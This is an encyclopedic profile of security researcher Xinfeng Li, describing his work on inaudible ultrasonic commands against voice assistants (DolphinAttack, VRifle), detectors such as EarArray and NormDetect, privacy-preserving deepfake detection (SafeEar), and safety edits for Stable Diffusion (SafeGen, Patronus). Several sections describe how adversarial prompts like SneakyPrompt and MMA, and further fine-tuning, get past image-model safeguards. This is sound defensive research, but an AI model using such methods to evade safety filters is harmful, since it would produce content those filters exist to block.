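# Xinfeng Li: career and research in voice, image-model and AI agent security

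## Career from Zhejiang University to Singapore and Hong Kong

Xinfeng Li is a computer security researcher and an assistant professor in the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). He took up the post on 3 August 2026, according to PolyU's *Welcome On Board* (2026). Before that, he was a postdoctoral research fellow at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He had earlier spent almost nine years at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, as an undergraduate and then a doctoral student. Older copies of his homepage still list him in Singapore or Hangzhou.

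He first studied voice assistants and how sounds that people cannot hear can fool a microphone. Towards the end of his doctorate he turned to image generators and chatbots, and since then he has worked mostly on AI agents and on models that process sound or images.

A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to an input. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text with sound or images. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser, that it uses to carry out tasks in several steps. On his homepage, Li also counts Stable Diffusion as an LLM, but it is an image generator. The difference matters because his best-known work on Stable Diffusion changes the part of the model that forms images and leaves the part that reads text unchanged.

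### Hangzhou, 2015 to 2024

Li studied in Zhejiang University's College of Electrical Engineering from September 2015 to June 2019, won a National Scholarship in 2018 and graduated from an honours class named after Edison. He did his doctorate at the college's Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab) from June 2019 to June 2024. He names Wenyuan Xu, Xiaoyu Ji and Chen Yan as his co-supervisors.

USSLab says its main concern is the security of embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with a network connection). Much of its work is about sensors, which turn something physical, such as sound or light, into an electrical signal. An amplifier and a filter condition the signal, and a converter turns it into numbers for a processor. Yan (2025), in *Analog Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, counts more than 14 sensors in a smartphone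 and 60 to 100 in a car. Software usually uses these numbers without checking them. An attacker who finds a signal that the sensor's circuits respond to, but that its designers never meant it to pick up, can therefore give the software false readings without breaking into it.

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which all three of Li's supervisors co-authored, calls such weaknesses "out-of-band" vulnerabilities. It criticises the field's case-by-case development and says that the range of possible attack signals is infinite, which makes it hard to say in general what a defence has to stop.

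Ji's publication list includes work on phantom touches on touchscreens, keystrokes injected into a keyboard by electromagnetic interference, lasers that interfere with traffic light recognition, and sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser until recognition software mislabels the image. The lab's most famous result is DolphinAttack, a 2017 method of giving voice assistants commands that people cannot hear. It won USSLab a best paper award at CCS, one of the four leading conferences in computer security.

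The three supervisors work so closely together that their interests are hard to separate. Xu lists wireless networking and embedded systems as her fields and says she is particularly interested in "diving into the analog world". She and her colleagues have examined Tesla cars, smartphones and smart speakers, and Tesla named her to its hall of fame for security researchers in 2014 and 2016. Of the three, Ji has published on the widest range of physical channels, including power supplies and charging cables. Some of Ji's papers describe protections, such as a camera that resists facial recognition and a microphone that guards the privacy of a speaker's voice. Ji also has a 2026 paper on physical attacks against AI models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements.

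Yan earned his own doctorate at USSLab. His entry in InfoconDB, a directory of conference speakers, lists his interests at the time as the security and privacy of wireless communication and embedded systems, including cars and analog sensors. He also wrote a report with Xu and the American researcher Kevin Fu on the supposed "sonic weapon" in Cuba. The report discussed ultrasound and the distortion it can produce.

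### Why security researchers publish attacks

Much of this work consists of breaking systems and explaining how. Criminals can read the papers too, and nobody can rewire the microphone in a phone that has already been sold. Security researchers mostly accept this risk, reasoning that the weakness exists whether or not anyone writes about it and that manufacturers are slow to fix a flaw nobody has demonstrated. They usually warn the manufacturer before publishing, and halls of fame like Tesla's reward people for doing so.

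Researchers also need attacks to test defences against. Calling a device "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, so researchers write a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A filter that stops an attacker who has never heard of it may fail against one who has studied it. Attacks on AI systems often use an adversarial input, which is designed to make a model fail or misbehave and frequently looks or sounds harmless to a person. To compare many systems fairly, researchers build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests run on every system. A good score doesn't show that a system can resist attacks the benchmark leaves out.

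Li's supervisors teach attacks before defences. Xu, in *Analogy Cyber Security*, covers threats to sensors and ends with defences. Yan's slides cover whether sensors malfunction under attack, then how the whole system behaves when they do, and finally how to make their measurements trustworthy. Li began with defence. EarArray, the earliest paper on his homepage, describes a way to detect DolphinAttack. A conference accepted it in December 2020, three years after his lab published the attack. By 2022 he was also designing inaudible attacks.

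### Singapore and the move to Hong Kong

Li's NTU fellowship most likely began in late 2024 or 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. A version of his homepage with news up to August 2024 gives a Zhejiang email address and lists no post in Singapore. Researchers don't always update their homepages, though, so a start in summer 2024 is also possible. He was certainly at NTU by 21 January 2026, when he gave an online seminar at Hong Kong Baptist University as an NTU postdoctoral fellow (Li 2026, *Agentic AI System Security Through the Lens of Real-World Interaction*).

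His hosts were XiaoFeng Wang and Wei Dong, neither of whom specializes in sensors. Wang was also new to NTU. *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)*, published by the university, lists him as a professor of cybersecurity in the College of Computing and Data Science. He had previously worked at Indiana University for about two decades. Wang made his name by finding flaws in widely used systems, such as online payment, single sign-on (one login for many sites), Android and iOS. He also did early work on the privacy of human genome data. More recently, he became interested in confidential computing, which runs computations in an isolated part of the hardware to protect data while it is being processed. By 2024 he was also studying LLMs, including what private information leaks from them and how criminals trade in them.

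Dong works on the mathematics of private data. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him, as *Wei Dong 0007*, in the same NTU college. He explains the standard he works with, differential privacy, in *Practical Data Analytics under Differential Privacy*, a talk from his time as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University. Differential privacy requires a database query to give practically indistinguishable results with or without any one person's record, so that nobody can reason back from the answer to the individual. The usual method is to add a carefully chosen amount of random noise.

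Li's joint papers with Dong share Dong's concern with privacy more than Dong's method of adding noise to databases. Two of them are about models that infer private facts about people from voice recordings or images, which such noise would not prevent. Wang's influence is easier to see. USSLab's researchers start with a circuit and ask what it will wrongly respond to, whereas Wang starts with everyday software and asks how someone could abuse it. Li's later work on agents that browse the web is much closer to Wang's approach.

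Li's description of his research changed over the same years. In August 2024 he described his field as the security of AI and the internet of things. A later version of his homepage names multimodal AI as his special focus, and a version with news up to March 2026 lists LLM and agent safety first. PolyU's notice mentions agentic AI systems and multimodal LLMs but not microphones or ultrasound.

### Co-authors and roles

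The author lists on Li's homepage show the change in more detail. Of the 26 selected papers there, twelve are dated 2021 to 2024, twelve are dated 2025 or 2026, and two are undated.

| | 2021–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 12 | 12 |
| Li as sole first author | 6 | 2 |
| Li as joint first author | 0 | 2 |
| Li as corresponding author | 0 | 5 |
| Papers with Wenyuan Xu | 12 | 5 |
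| Papers with XiaoFeng Wang or Wei Dong | 0 | 6 |

(One paper, the AudioTrust benchmark for audio models, gives only initials. The counts take its W. Xu, X. Wang and W. Dong to be Li's former supervisor and his two hosts.)

Xu co-wrote all twelve earlier papers, Ji eleven and Yan seven. Yanjiao Chen and Jiangyi Deng, also in Hangzhou, appear together on four of the 26 papers, all on generative AI. SafeGen and Patronus restrict what an image generator can produce, Legilimens screens the output of LLMs, and Raconteur uses an LLM to explain computer commands. So Li's move from microphone research to generative models began with colleagues in Hangzhou, well before he had hosts in Singapore.

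Among the new co-authors on the later papers, Lixu Wang and Xiaojun Jia have three each and Qingsong Wen has four. Some earlier co-authors also appear. Xu co-wrote five of the later papers, but conferences had accepted two of those by November 2024, within months of the end of Li's doctorate, so those two effectively belong to the Hangzhou years. Jialin Wu, the first author of Legilimens in 2024, is also the first author of a 2026 paper with Li and XiaoFeng Wang.

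Li's role as an author also changed. In this field the first author has normally done most of the work, while the corresponding author handles the paper's correspondence and has often supervised the work. In Hangzhou, Li's supervisors were the corresponding authors. Ji's publication list marks Ji as corresponding author of EarArray and of a 2022 paper on voiceprints, and Yan as corresponding author of a 2023 paper with Li as first author. From 2025, Li is corresponding author of five papers, including a survey of threats to LLM agents; AgentAuditor, a method for judging whether agents behave safely; and AudioTrust, which lists him last of 34 authors, a position senior researchers usually take.

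Li appears to be partway through the usual move from student to supervisor. He is still first author of WebCloak, a 2026 paper on web agents that harvest data from sites, and he shares the corresponding author role with Dong on one of the five papers. Corresponding authorship is also weak evidence of who did what, since author lists do not show how a group divided the work.

Li's homepage is a better starting point than a bibliography for repeating the count, because other researchers share his name. For example, dblp lists a paper on identifying crop pests alongside his work on voice attacks.

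### Awards and service

Li's most notable honour is the ACM SIGSAC China Doctoral Dissertation Award, which he dates to 2025. SIGSAC is the security special interest group of the ACM, the largest international computing society. Li writes "1st" beside the award, which could mean first place or the first time it was given. PolyU mentions the award without a rank, and neither Li nor PolyU gives the thesis title. Yan won a different dissertation prize in 2021, from the ACM's China council, which gives it to at most two graduates a year across all of computing. Li also lists a 2023 doctoral research prize and a 2022 "Best Security Partner" award from the phone maker OPPO.

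He has reviewed papers for the main security conferences since 2019, at first as an external reviewer helping committee members at their request. For 2026, he lists himself as a programme committee member for CCS and an area chair for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. An area chair reads the reviews of a batch of submissions and recommends which to accept.

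## Voice security: inaudible commands and fake speech

Li's early work deals with a problem that his lab made public two years before he began his doctorate there. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave commands to phones, smart speakers and a car using only ultrasound, which is sound above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system. The attacker never touches the device or installs anything on it. They tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, and every attack worked on at least one of the systems.

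### Why microphones pick up commands nobody can hear

Inaudible commands can work even though manufacturers design microphones for audible sound, because the filter that removes higher frequencies comes too late in the circuit.

An ideal microphone is linear, meaning that its output is a scaled copy of the sound that reaches it. A real one also adds a little of the square of that sound:

output = A × s + B × s²

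Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are fixed numbers that depend on the microphone. Squaring creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. For example, suppose s is the sum of two tones, both too high to hear, whose frequencies differ by 400 cycles a second. Its square includes the product of the two tones, which contains a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. The circuit therefore produces a tone of 400 cycles a second, which is in the audible range but was not in the air.

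A voice is a mixture of many tones, and an attacker can shift a whole spoken command up into ultrasound so that the squared term brings it back down. The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the command, which now looks much like ordinary speech. Software updates can't remove a microphone's non-linearity, so most defences try to detect the attack instead.

The original attack had practical limits. *DolphinAttack* worked from up to about 175 cm away, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). Voice assistants also tend to light up or answer aloud when they receive a command, so an alert owner might notice the attack.

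### Two detectors: EarArray and NormDetect

The first detectors looked for traces that the squared term leaves in a recording, but these traces differ between microphones, and a skilled attacker can remove them. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021, with Li as third author) instead uses the way sound travels. Ultrasound fades faster in air than audible sound and bends less around objects. A human voice therefore reaches all of a smart speaker's microphones at similar strength, while an ultrasonic command is strong on the near side and weak on the far side. EarArray compares signal strength across the microphones, and a simple classifier flags differences too large for a human voice.

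In tests, EarArray identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. It also estimated which of four directions an attack came from, with 97.89% accuracy for the worst direction and 100% for the other three. Detection was weakest when two ultrasound sources faced the device from opposite sides at equal distances, which evened out the shadow. Accuracy then fell to 91.1%, and EarArray caught 85.7% of the attacks.

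EarArray needs separate recordings from at least three microphones, preferably facing different ways. Of the 19 products that Zhang and colleagues list, 15 had three or more microphones. But the makers didn't let outside software record from each one separately, so owners could not install EarArray themselves, although a manufacturer could add it to a new product. The team instead built its own test devices, a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-sized block with three. The block's result was still above 96.8%. The cylinder had four of its microphones around the side, whereas the popular smart speakers of the time had all of theirs on top, so the 99% figure may somewhat overstate how well EarArray would protect speakers already in people's homes.

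NormDetect requires much less of the device. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes it as software that needs no hardware changes. It also needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because attacks look different on every device, while normal speech looks fairly similar on all of them. NormDetect learns the patterns of normal speech and then tries to rebuild each new recording from them. Attacks are rebuilt less accurately than normal speech, so a large mismatch with the original recording indicates an attack.

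A detector like this scores every recording and blocks those that score past a chosen threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more of the owner's commands. The **equal error rate (EER)** is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of normal commands blocked equals the percentage of attacks missed, and a lower EER is better. Suppose a test has 1,000 normal commands and 500 attacks. At one threshold, the detector blocks 50 normal commands (5%) and misses 5 attacks (1%). The tester makes it less sensitive until it blocks 20 normal commands (2%) and misses 10 attacks (2%), so the EER is 2%.

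Across 383,320 test samples from 24 devices, NormDetect had an average equal error rate of 2.23%, measured at the setting where it misses attacks as often as it blocks normal commands. Its AUC was 99.48%, which is the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal recording. These are strong results, though a user who gives an assistant 50 commands a day would still have about one blocked at that setting. They are hard to compare with EarArray's 99%, which comes from a much smaller test on home-made devices. NormDetect's main advantage is that it could protect phones people already own.

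*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 98% for a detector that covers simple sensors and recorders as well as phones and tablets. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) uses a specially structured material built into the device's casing to defend against inaudible commands, adversarial sounds and lasers, with no extra software.

### VRifle: changing what a user appears to say

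Li's publication list also includes three papers from 2022 and 2023 on using inaudible sound to plant backdoors, or hidden triggers, in systems that recognise speech or speakers. VRifle, the best known of his attacks, deals with a weakness of *DolphinAttack*. If someone such as the owner is talking while an ordinary inaudible command plays, the two signals mix and the command is lost. In a test of this on four phones, the speech recognition system got about 96% of the command's characters wrong.

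VRifle, an attack presented in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), plays an inaudible adversarial sound while the user speaks. The sound mixes with the user's speech and makes the system transcribe something the attacker chose. The attacker prepares the sound in advance without knowing what the user will say. The assistant's blinking light does not reveal the attack because the assistant is already responding to the user.

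The attack succeeded every time at up to nine metres and 88.7% of the time at ten, then weakened at greater distances. Li's homepage says one perturbation can tamper with more than 28,000 speech samples, but the paper's figures are a little lower. Out of 29,150 recordings not used to prepare the attack, one sound made the system transcribe 27,531 (94%) as silence, and a different sound made it transcribe 18,946 (65%) as "open the door". Both counts come from a computer model of how the ultrasound would arrive, and the tests with real loudspeakers and phones used far fewer recordings.

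The team also had full access to the inner workings of its target, DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition model from 2016, and fitted the attack to a particular phone model. When they tried a sound made for one phone on four other devices, the success rate ranged from 31.7% to 94.2%. They say the attack is much less universal against a system whose workings the attacker can't see, which would include most commercial assistants.

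Existing defences worked poorly against VRifle. Compressing the audio or lowering its precision left the attack's success rate at 95.9% or higher. Filtering out most of the higher frequencies cut the rate to 12.5%, but an attacker who knew about the filter raised it back to 78.9%. The filter also made the system mistranscribe 41% of the characters in ordinary speech, up from about 11%, so few people would want to use it. LipRead, an earlier detector of inaudible commands, was only 45% accurate on VRifle, and 31% once the attacker adapted to it.

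Li and colleagues did not test VRifle against EarArray or NormDetect. They expect that defences based on the physical behaviour of ultrasound, such as EarArray, may still work, but note that these need special hardware. They also think an informed attacker could get past machine-learning detectors such as NormDetect, which they had published only a year earlier, although evading a detector would constrain the attack further and make it less universal. Detectors of this kind are the easiest defence to install but may also be the easiest to evade, though none of these papers tests this.

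### Wake phrases and voiceprints

Some assistants check whose voice they are hearing, and the phrase that wakes them affects how well they can do it. Vowels and nasal sounds such as "m" and "n" reveal a good deal about the shape of a speaker's mouth, throat and nose, while a short burst such as "t" reveals less. PROLE Score, which Ruiwen He, Li and three colleagues presented in 2022, rates phrases by how distinctive they make a speaker's voiceprint. Li says it should help manufacturers and users choose more secure phrases. A follow-up in 2024 also took speaking rate into account.

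### SafeEar: detecting fake voices without the words

Li's other main concern in audio is deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real voices that fraudsters use in phone calls. A company could check calls for deepfakes, but it would normally need the full recording, including any business secrets or medical details. In *SafeEar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that the company checks calls honestly but also eavesdrops.

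Their idea is that a voice clone has to copy how a person sounds, whatever the words are. Signs of forgery should therefore show up in the sound of the voice, and a detector should be able to manage without the words. SafeEar works in four steps:

1. A neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into short codes, cuts the recording into slices of 20 milliseconds. It describes each slice with eight codes, and each code records what the earlier ones left out.
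2. In training, the team pushed the first code to match the output of HuBERT, a speech model that is good at representing what someone says. The words end up in the first code. The other seven hold what is left, such as timbre (the character of a voice) and rhythm.
3. The user's phone, or another device the user trusts, throws away the first code. It condenses the other seven and rearranges the slices within each second.
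4. The company's detector receives only this scrambled remainder and decides whether the voice is real.

The team used the **word error rate (WER)** to test whether anyone could recover the words. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the original. If someone says "send the money on Friday" and the transcript reads "send money on Monday", "the" is missing and "Monday" is wrong, so the WER is two errors in five words, or 40%. A transcript with many added words can score above 100%. A high rate is good for privacy, but even the 40% transcript reveals that money is involved.

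To test whether an eavesdropper could recover the words, the team trained speech recognition systems on 960 hours of SafeEar's output paired with the correct text. The lowest word error rate (WER) they reached on English was 93.93%. One of these systems had a WER of 2.55% on ordinary recordings and 6.68% when given the first code instead, which is good evidence that the words are in the part that the phone discards. Li and colleagues say that all their WERs for SafeEar's output were above 93.93%, but one of their Chinese tests, in which they turned the codes back into sound, gave 90.89%, a difference that hardly matters in practice. The 68 volunteers who listened got about 98% of the English words and nearly all the Chinese ones wrong.

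The scrambling seems to add less protection than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues calculate that 50 slices can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, far too many to guess. But by default their prototype appears to just reverse the slices within each second, which anyone who knows the method could undo. When they tested the system with the slices back in the right order, listeners still got 96% of the English words wrong, so nearly all the protection comes from removing the first code.

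SafeEar hides what people say but not who is speaking, because the detector still receives timbre and rhythm, which can help identify a person. Li's later work on profiling people from audio shows why that might matter. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't offer a strong mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### How well SafeEar spots fakes

SafeEar gives up a little accuracy to protect privacy. The table compares its EER with those of three detectors that use the full recording.

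| EER (%) | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | CVoiceFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEar | 3.10 | 7.22 | 2.02 |
| AASIST | 1.20 | 9.15 | 1.89 |
| Rawformer | 1.05 | 8.72 | 1.28 |
| Wav2Vec2 + Transformer | 3.82 | 6.64 | 11.57 |

The two ASVspoof datasets are standard tests in English, and the 2021 one includes recordings sent over telephone and internet lines. The best result, 2.02%, is an average over five languages on CVoiceFake, a set of about 1.25 million real and fake samples that the team made. This test is also the most favorable of the three to the detector. The team split the samples at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the detector had trained on every language and all five methods of making fakes. None of those methods is newer than 2021.

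SafeEar was less accurate on languages absent from its training data. When trained only on English, it had an average equal error rate (EER) of 9.70% across the five languages and 15.92% on French. Training only on Chinese lowered the average to 5.19%. Li and colleagues conclude that practical detectors need more multilingual data.

They also leave out fakes designed to fool the detector, because attackers rarely know how a company's private system works. That assumption is common, but in VRifle, published the same year, the attacker has this kind of knowledge about a speech recognition system.

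The extended journal version, *Critical Information Only* (2026), adds reverberation (room echo) to the training and uses five datasets instead of the original's four. Both changes should better show how SafeEar handles varied recordings.

A detector with a low EER can still have serious problems in use, as Zhou and Wang (2026) found with a different detector in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*. Researchers calculate an EER by using the correct answers to find the setting that makes the two error rates equal, but a company checking live calls has to choose the setting beforehand. Zhou and Wang's detector had an EER of 0.21% on the kind of data it had trained on, and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips from the internet. When they kept the original setting for In-the-Wild, the detector accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech.

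Zhou and Wang did not test SafeEar, so their results don't give its failure rate. But SafeEar's main results are also EERs, which don't measure how well it would work if a company chose a setting on one kind of recording and used it on another. The EER rose enough on unfamiliar languages that this would be worth testing before anyone relied on SafeEar.

Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections for fake-speech detectors that need no labelled examples of the new data, and none lowered the equal error rate by more than 1% of its value. The most helpful one moved the decision threshold, which cut the share of genuine speech rejected on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%. On part of ASVspoof 2021, the same correction let through every fake. It assumes that real and fake recordings are about equally common, but 96% of the recordings in that part were fake.

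## SafeGen: removing sexually explicit images from an image generator

SafeGen edits an image generator so that it can't produce sexually explicit pictures, whatever the user types. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a free model that people can run on their own computers. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check every prompt and image. But Stable Diffusion users can delete the safety filter from the code, so lasting protection has to be part of the model itself.

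### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict that noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors.
2. The program draws random noise in a compressed form of the image, called the latent.
3. A network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, and the program removes some of it. SafeGen's tests normally repeat this step 50 times.
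4. A decoder expands the cleaned latent into a full image.

The U-Net contains two kinds of attention layer, which combine information from different places. An attention layer uses weights learned in training to compute vectors called queries, keys and values. For each query, it outputs an average of the values, weighted by how closely each value's key matches the query.

In **cross-attention**, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the prompt, so the word "umbrella" influences the part of the picture where an umbrella is forming. In **self-attention**, all three come from the image, so the layer relates parts of the picture to each other, such as an arm to the rest of a body. SafeGen changes only the self-attention weights.

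### Why SafeGen targets images instead of words

Earlier defences mostly worked on words. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the cross-attention layers so that the model treats "nudity" as blank. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each image away from a list of forbidden concepts. Both also affect words with similar meanings, but an adversarial prompt can suggest sex without using any such word, for example by naming pornographic actors. SneakyPrompt, an automated attack, searches for replacement words, some of them nonsense, that still produce explicit images.

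Li and colleagues argue that nobody can list all these prompts. But explicit images look much alike, so a small number of examples should be enough to train a model not to draw them. This would also take far less computing time than removing explicit images from the training data and retraining the model from scratch, which took the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 up to 200,000 hours.

### What the edit does

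SafeGen's training data consists of 100 sets of three images. Each set has a nude image, the same image with a thick mosaic over the nudity, and an unrelated everyday photo of people. An automated tool added the mosaics, so the researchers didn't have to look at or label the images.

The training adds identical noise to the nude image and its mosaicked copy, and gives the U-Net a blank prompt. It then adjusts the self-attention weights over 1,000 steps to reduce two errors, or losses:

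- The **mosaic loss** is low when the U-Net starts from the noisy nude image and ends up with the mosaicked one. To do this, it has to remove the added noise plus the difference between the two images. In effect, the U-Net learns to treat nudity as more noise.
- The **preservation loss** is low when the U-Net still restores the everyday photo correctly.

The training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = 0.1 × mosaic loss + 0.9 × preservation loss

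Li and colleagues say that a larger weight on the mosaic loss tends to remove more nudity, but their results don't show this. Removal was 99.0% when the mosaic loss had a weight of 0.1 and the other loss 0.9, and 98.6% when the weights were equal. Equal weights also made ordinary images match their prompts less well, which is a good reason to keep the mosaic weight low.

### Why shared weights matter

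SafeGen trains with blank prompts but has to work with real ones. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

final = unprompted + 7.5 × (prompted − unprompted)

The usual guidance scale, 7.5, amplifies the difference the prompt makes, so the image follows the prompt more closely. The formula is equivalent to 7.5 × prompted − 6.5 × unprompted, so the unprompted prediction has a negative weight.

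If the edit shifts only the unprompted prediction one unit towards a mosaic, the final prediction moves 6.5 units away from the mosaic. If both predictions shift one unit towards it, so does the final one. In this simplified picture, the edit moves the final prediction away from the mosaic unless the prompted prediction shifts at least 87% as far as the unprompted one.

SafeGen can work because the same U-Net, with the same self-attention weights, makes both the prompted and unprompted predictions. The prompted prediction has to change, although Li and colleagues describe the method as making the unprompted process safe "without interfering with" the prompted one. Their description is true of the cross-attention weights, which stay the same. We can't tell from the formula whether the prompted prediction changes enough, so that has to be tested with real prompts.

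### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main measure is the **nudity removal rate**. A program called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in images from the original model and from the protected one, and the rate is the percentage by which the count falls.

The team used four sets of prompts. Two came from SneakyPrompt, one with natural words (N) and one with made-up words (P). The third has 931 sexual prompts from I2P that people had shared on the website lexica.art. The largest, NSFW-56k, has 56,000 captions that an AI model wrote for pornographic images.

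| Nudity removal rate (%) | SneakyPrompt-N | SneakyPrompt-P | I2P (sexual) | NSFW-56k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 99.4 |
| ESD | 84.2 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 81.8 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| Safety filter | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 | 66.4 |

On NSFW-56k, NudeNet found 4,533 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 27 in SafeGen's, a 99.4% reduction. When Li and colleagues repeated the edit with five random choices of the 100 image sets, the count stayed between 27 and 32, so the exact choice of images seems to matter little.

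Li and colleagues give SafeGen's average removal rate as 95.6% in the text, but the four rates in their table average 97.1%. The 95.6% is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which they reported slightly lower rates. Those rates average 96.5%, but they gave the average as 95.6% there too, perhaps because someone swapped two digits. In the abstract of the conference version, they quote only the best rate, 99.4%.

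The other doubtful figure is the 98.2% on SneakyPrompt-N. In a separate test on 200 of these prompts, SafeGen alone removed 92.8%, and it reached 98.2% only when combined with the strongest SLD setting. ESD, SLD and the safety filter have the same rates in both tests, so the 98.2% in the main table may belong to the combination, though the smaller sample could also explain the difference. Even 92.8% would be clearly better than ESD's 84.2%.

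### The cost to ordinary images

To check whether SafeGen damaged harmless images, the team generated pictures from 25,000 captions of everyday photos. They measured the FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. SafeGen's FID was 20.31, against 20.05 for the original model and 27.57 for the strongest SLD setting, so the damage was small, at least on average.

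The team also asked 82 adults to judge images. Each adult saw 30 images that SafeGen had produced from adversarial prompts, and about two of the 2,460 judgements (0.08%) were that an image was explicit. In a larger test with 100 images per method, the adults judged SafeGen's images explicit 0.07% of the time, compared with 22.35% for images that had passed the safety filter. They also reviewed 1,500 harmless images and judged that SafeGen had wrongly obscured fewer than 1.4% of them.

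This test included the tool that had made the mosaics for SafeGen's training, applied here to finished images. Participants still considered 45.83% of the results explicit, and they disagreed widely about whether a mosaic makes a picture acceptable. SafeGen did much better than covering nudity after an image was generated.

At least one number in the study looks wrong or rescaled. Participants rated how well images matched explicit prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, but the paper gives SafeGen an average of 0.16.

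### Nudity, sculptures and blurred pictures

Counting body parts is an imperfect way to measure explicitness because it can miss explicit scenes in which people are clothed and flag nude statues, which usually aren't explicit. In the user study, participants still found many images from ESD and SLD explicit. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods tend to put clothes on people without making the scene less sexual. They left feet and armpits out of NudeNet's count and present the user study as a check on that count.

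They also acknowledge that SafeGen can wrongly obscure nude sculptures. They say that adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the harmless training images reduced the problem.

*PromptSafe* (2025), which describes a rival defence, criticises the images SafeGen produces in place of explicit ones as often "semantically void or vague". The complaint is reasonable, because SafeGen is trained to produce a mosaic, so someone who words an innocent request carelessly gets a useless picture when a clothed figure might have been fine. But SafeGen contains no detector and all the editing takes place before it generates an image, so *PromptSafe* is wrong to say that it detects and erases concepts during generation.

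Li and colleagues suggest combining SafeGen with methods that add clothing. In their tests, adding the strongest SLD setting removed more nudity but made ordinary images match their prompts less closely.

### Lower removal rates in later tests

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested SafeGen on six sets of prompts, also with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own defence, SafeGuider, checks the text encoder's output for signs of an unsafe prompt. If it finds any, it removes words until the prompt seems safe, so the user still gets a meaningful picture.

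| Nudity removal rate (%) | SafeGen | ESD | SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (sexual) | 58.58 | 80.99 | 83.33 |
| SneakyPrompt | 85.62 | 83.60 | 88.52 |
| META (sexual) | 79.03 | 80.34 | 86.61 |
| MMA | 92.31 | 80.92 | 93.32 |
| Ring-A-Bell (sexual) | 76.81 | 59.01 | 81.71 |
| P4D | 73.27 | 58.61 | 82.57 |

The first three sets mostly use suggestive or indirect wording, and the last three add strange words or symbols chosen by an algorithm. SafeGen still removed most of the nudity in every set and beat ESD on four of the six. But its removal rate on I2P was 58.58%, far below the 92.7% in the original paper, and ESD did much better than it had there. Qi and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was best, and SafeGuider had trained on other prompts from META and MMA. Neither fact explains why SafeGen and ESD changed places on I2P, but differences in how the two teams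 set up NudeNet might.

Li's later work also suggests that SafeGen is weak on I2P. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) generated five images for each prompt and counted an attack as successful if human judges found at least one unsafe. On I2P, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against both SafeGen and the unprotected model. SafeGen may still have reduced the number of unsafe images per prompt, which this measure can miss, but an automatic classifier also found little difference, flagging 35% with SafeGen and 38% without it. SafeGen helped much more against the other two attacks, cutting the success rate from 47% to 16% for SneakyPrompt and from 85% to 10% for MMA.

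I2P's prompts come from a site for AI art, so many of the images may look like paintings or drawings. SafeGen's training images were probably mostly photographs, and the edit may work less well on other styles. None of these papers tests that explanation. Whatever the reason, the original 92.7% now looks too optimistic for prompts like these.

Later results agree better with the original paper on harmless images. Qi and colleagues say that defences such as SafeGen often make ordinary pictures stray from their prompts, but in their own test of how well images matched everyday captions, SafeGen scored 28.33 and the original model 28.41. They also describe SafeGen as weakening the influence of the text. This is misleading because SafeGen doesn't change the layers that bring in the prompt.

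### Patronus: protecting a model from its own users

SafeGen's threat model assumes an attacker who writes clever prompts but doesn't alter the model. Li has released SafeGen's code and edited weights, so anyone can download the protected model and train it further. When Li and colleagues tried this with 200 explicit images and captions, SafeGen's protection broke down after about ten training steps, and ESD's after one or two.

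Patronus is Li's attempt to fix this. In its first part, Li and colleagues train the decoder, which turns the latent into a visible image, to give a blank result for explicit latents and a normal picture for everything else. The decoder then works like a filter on finished images, but an attacker can't just delete it, because the model needs it to produce any picture.

The second part makes the decoder and the U-Net harder to retrain. It resembles a rehearsal of the attack:

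1. Make a temporary copy of the model and train it on explicit images for 20 steps, as an attacker would. The training settings vary from one round to the next.
2. Measure how well the copy has learned to produce explicit images.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Train on harmless images as well, so that ordinary pictures stay good.

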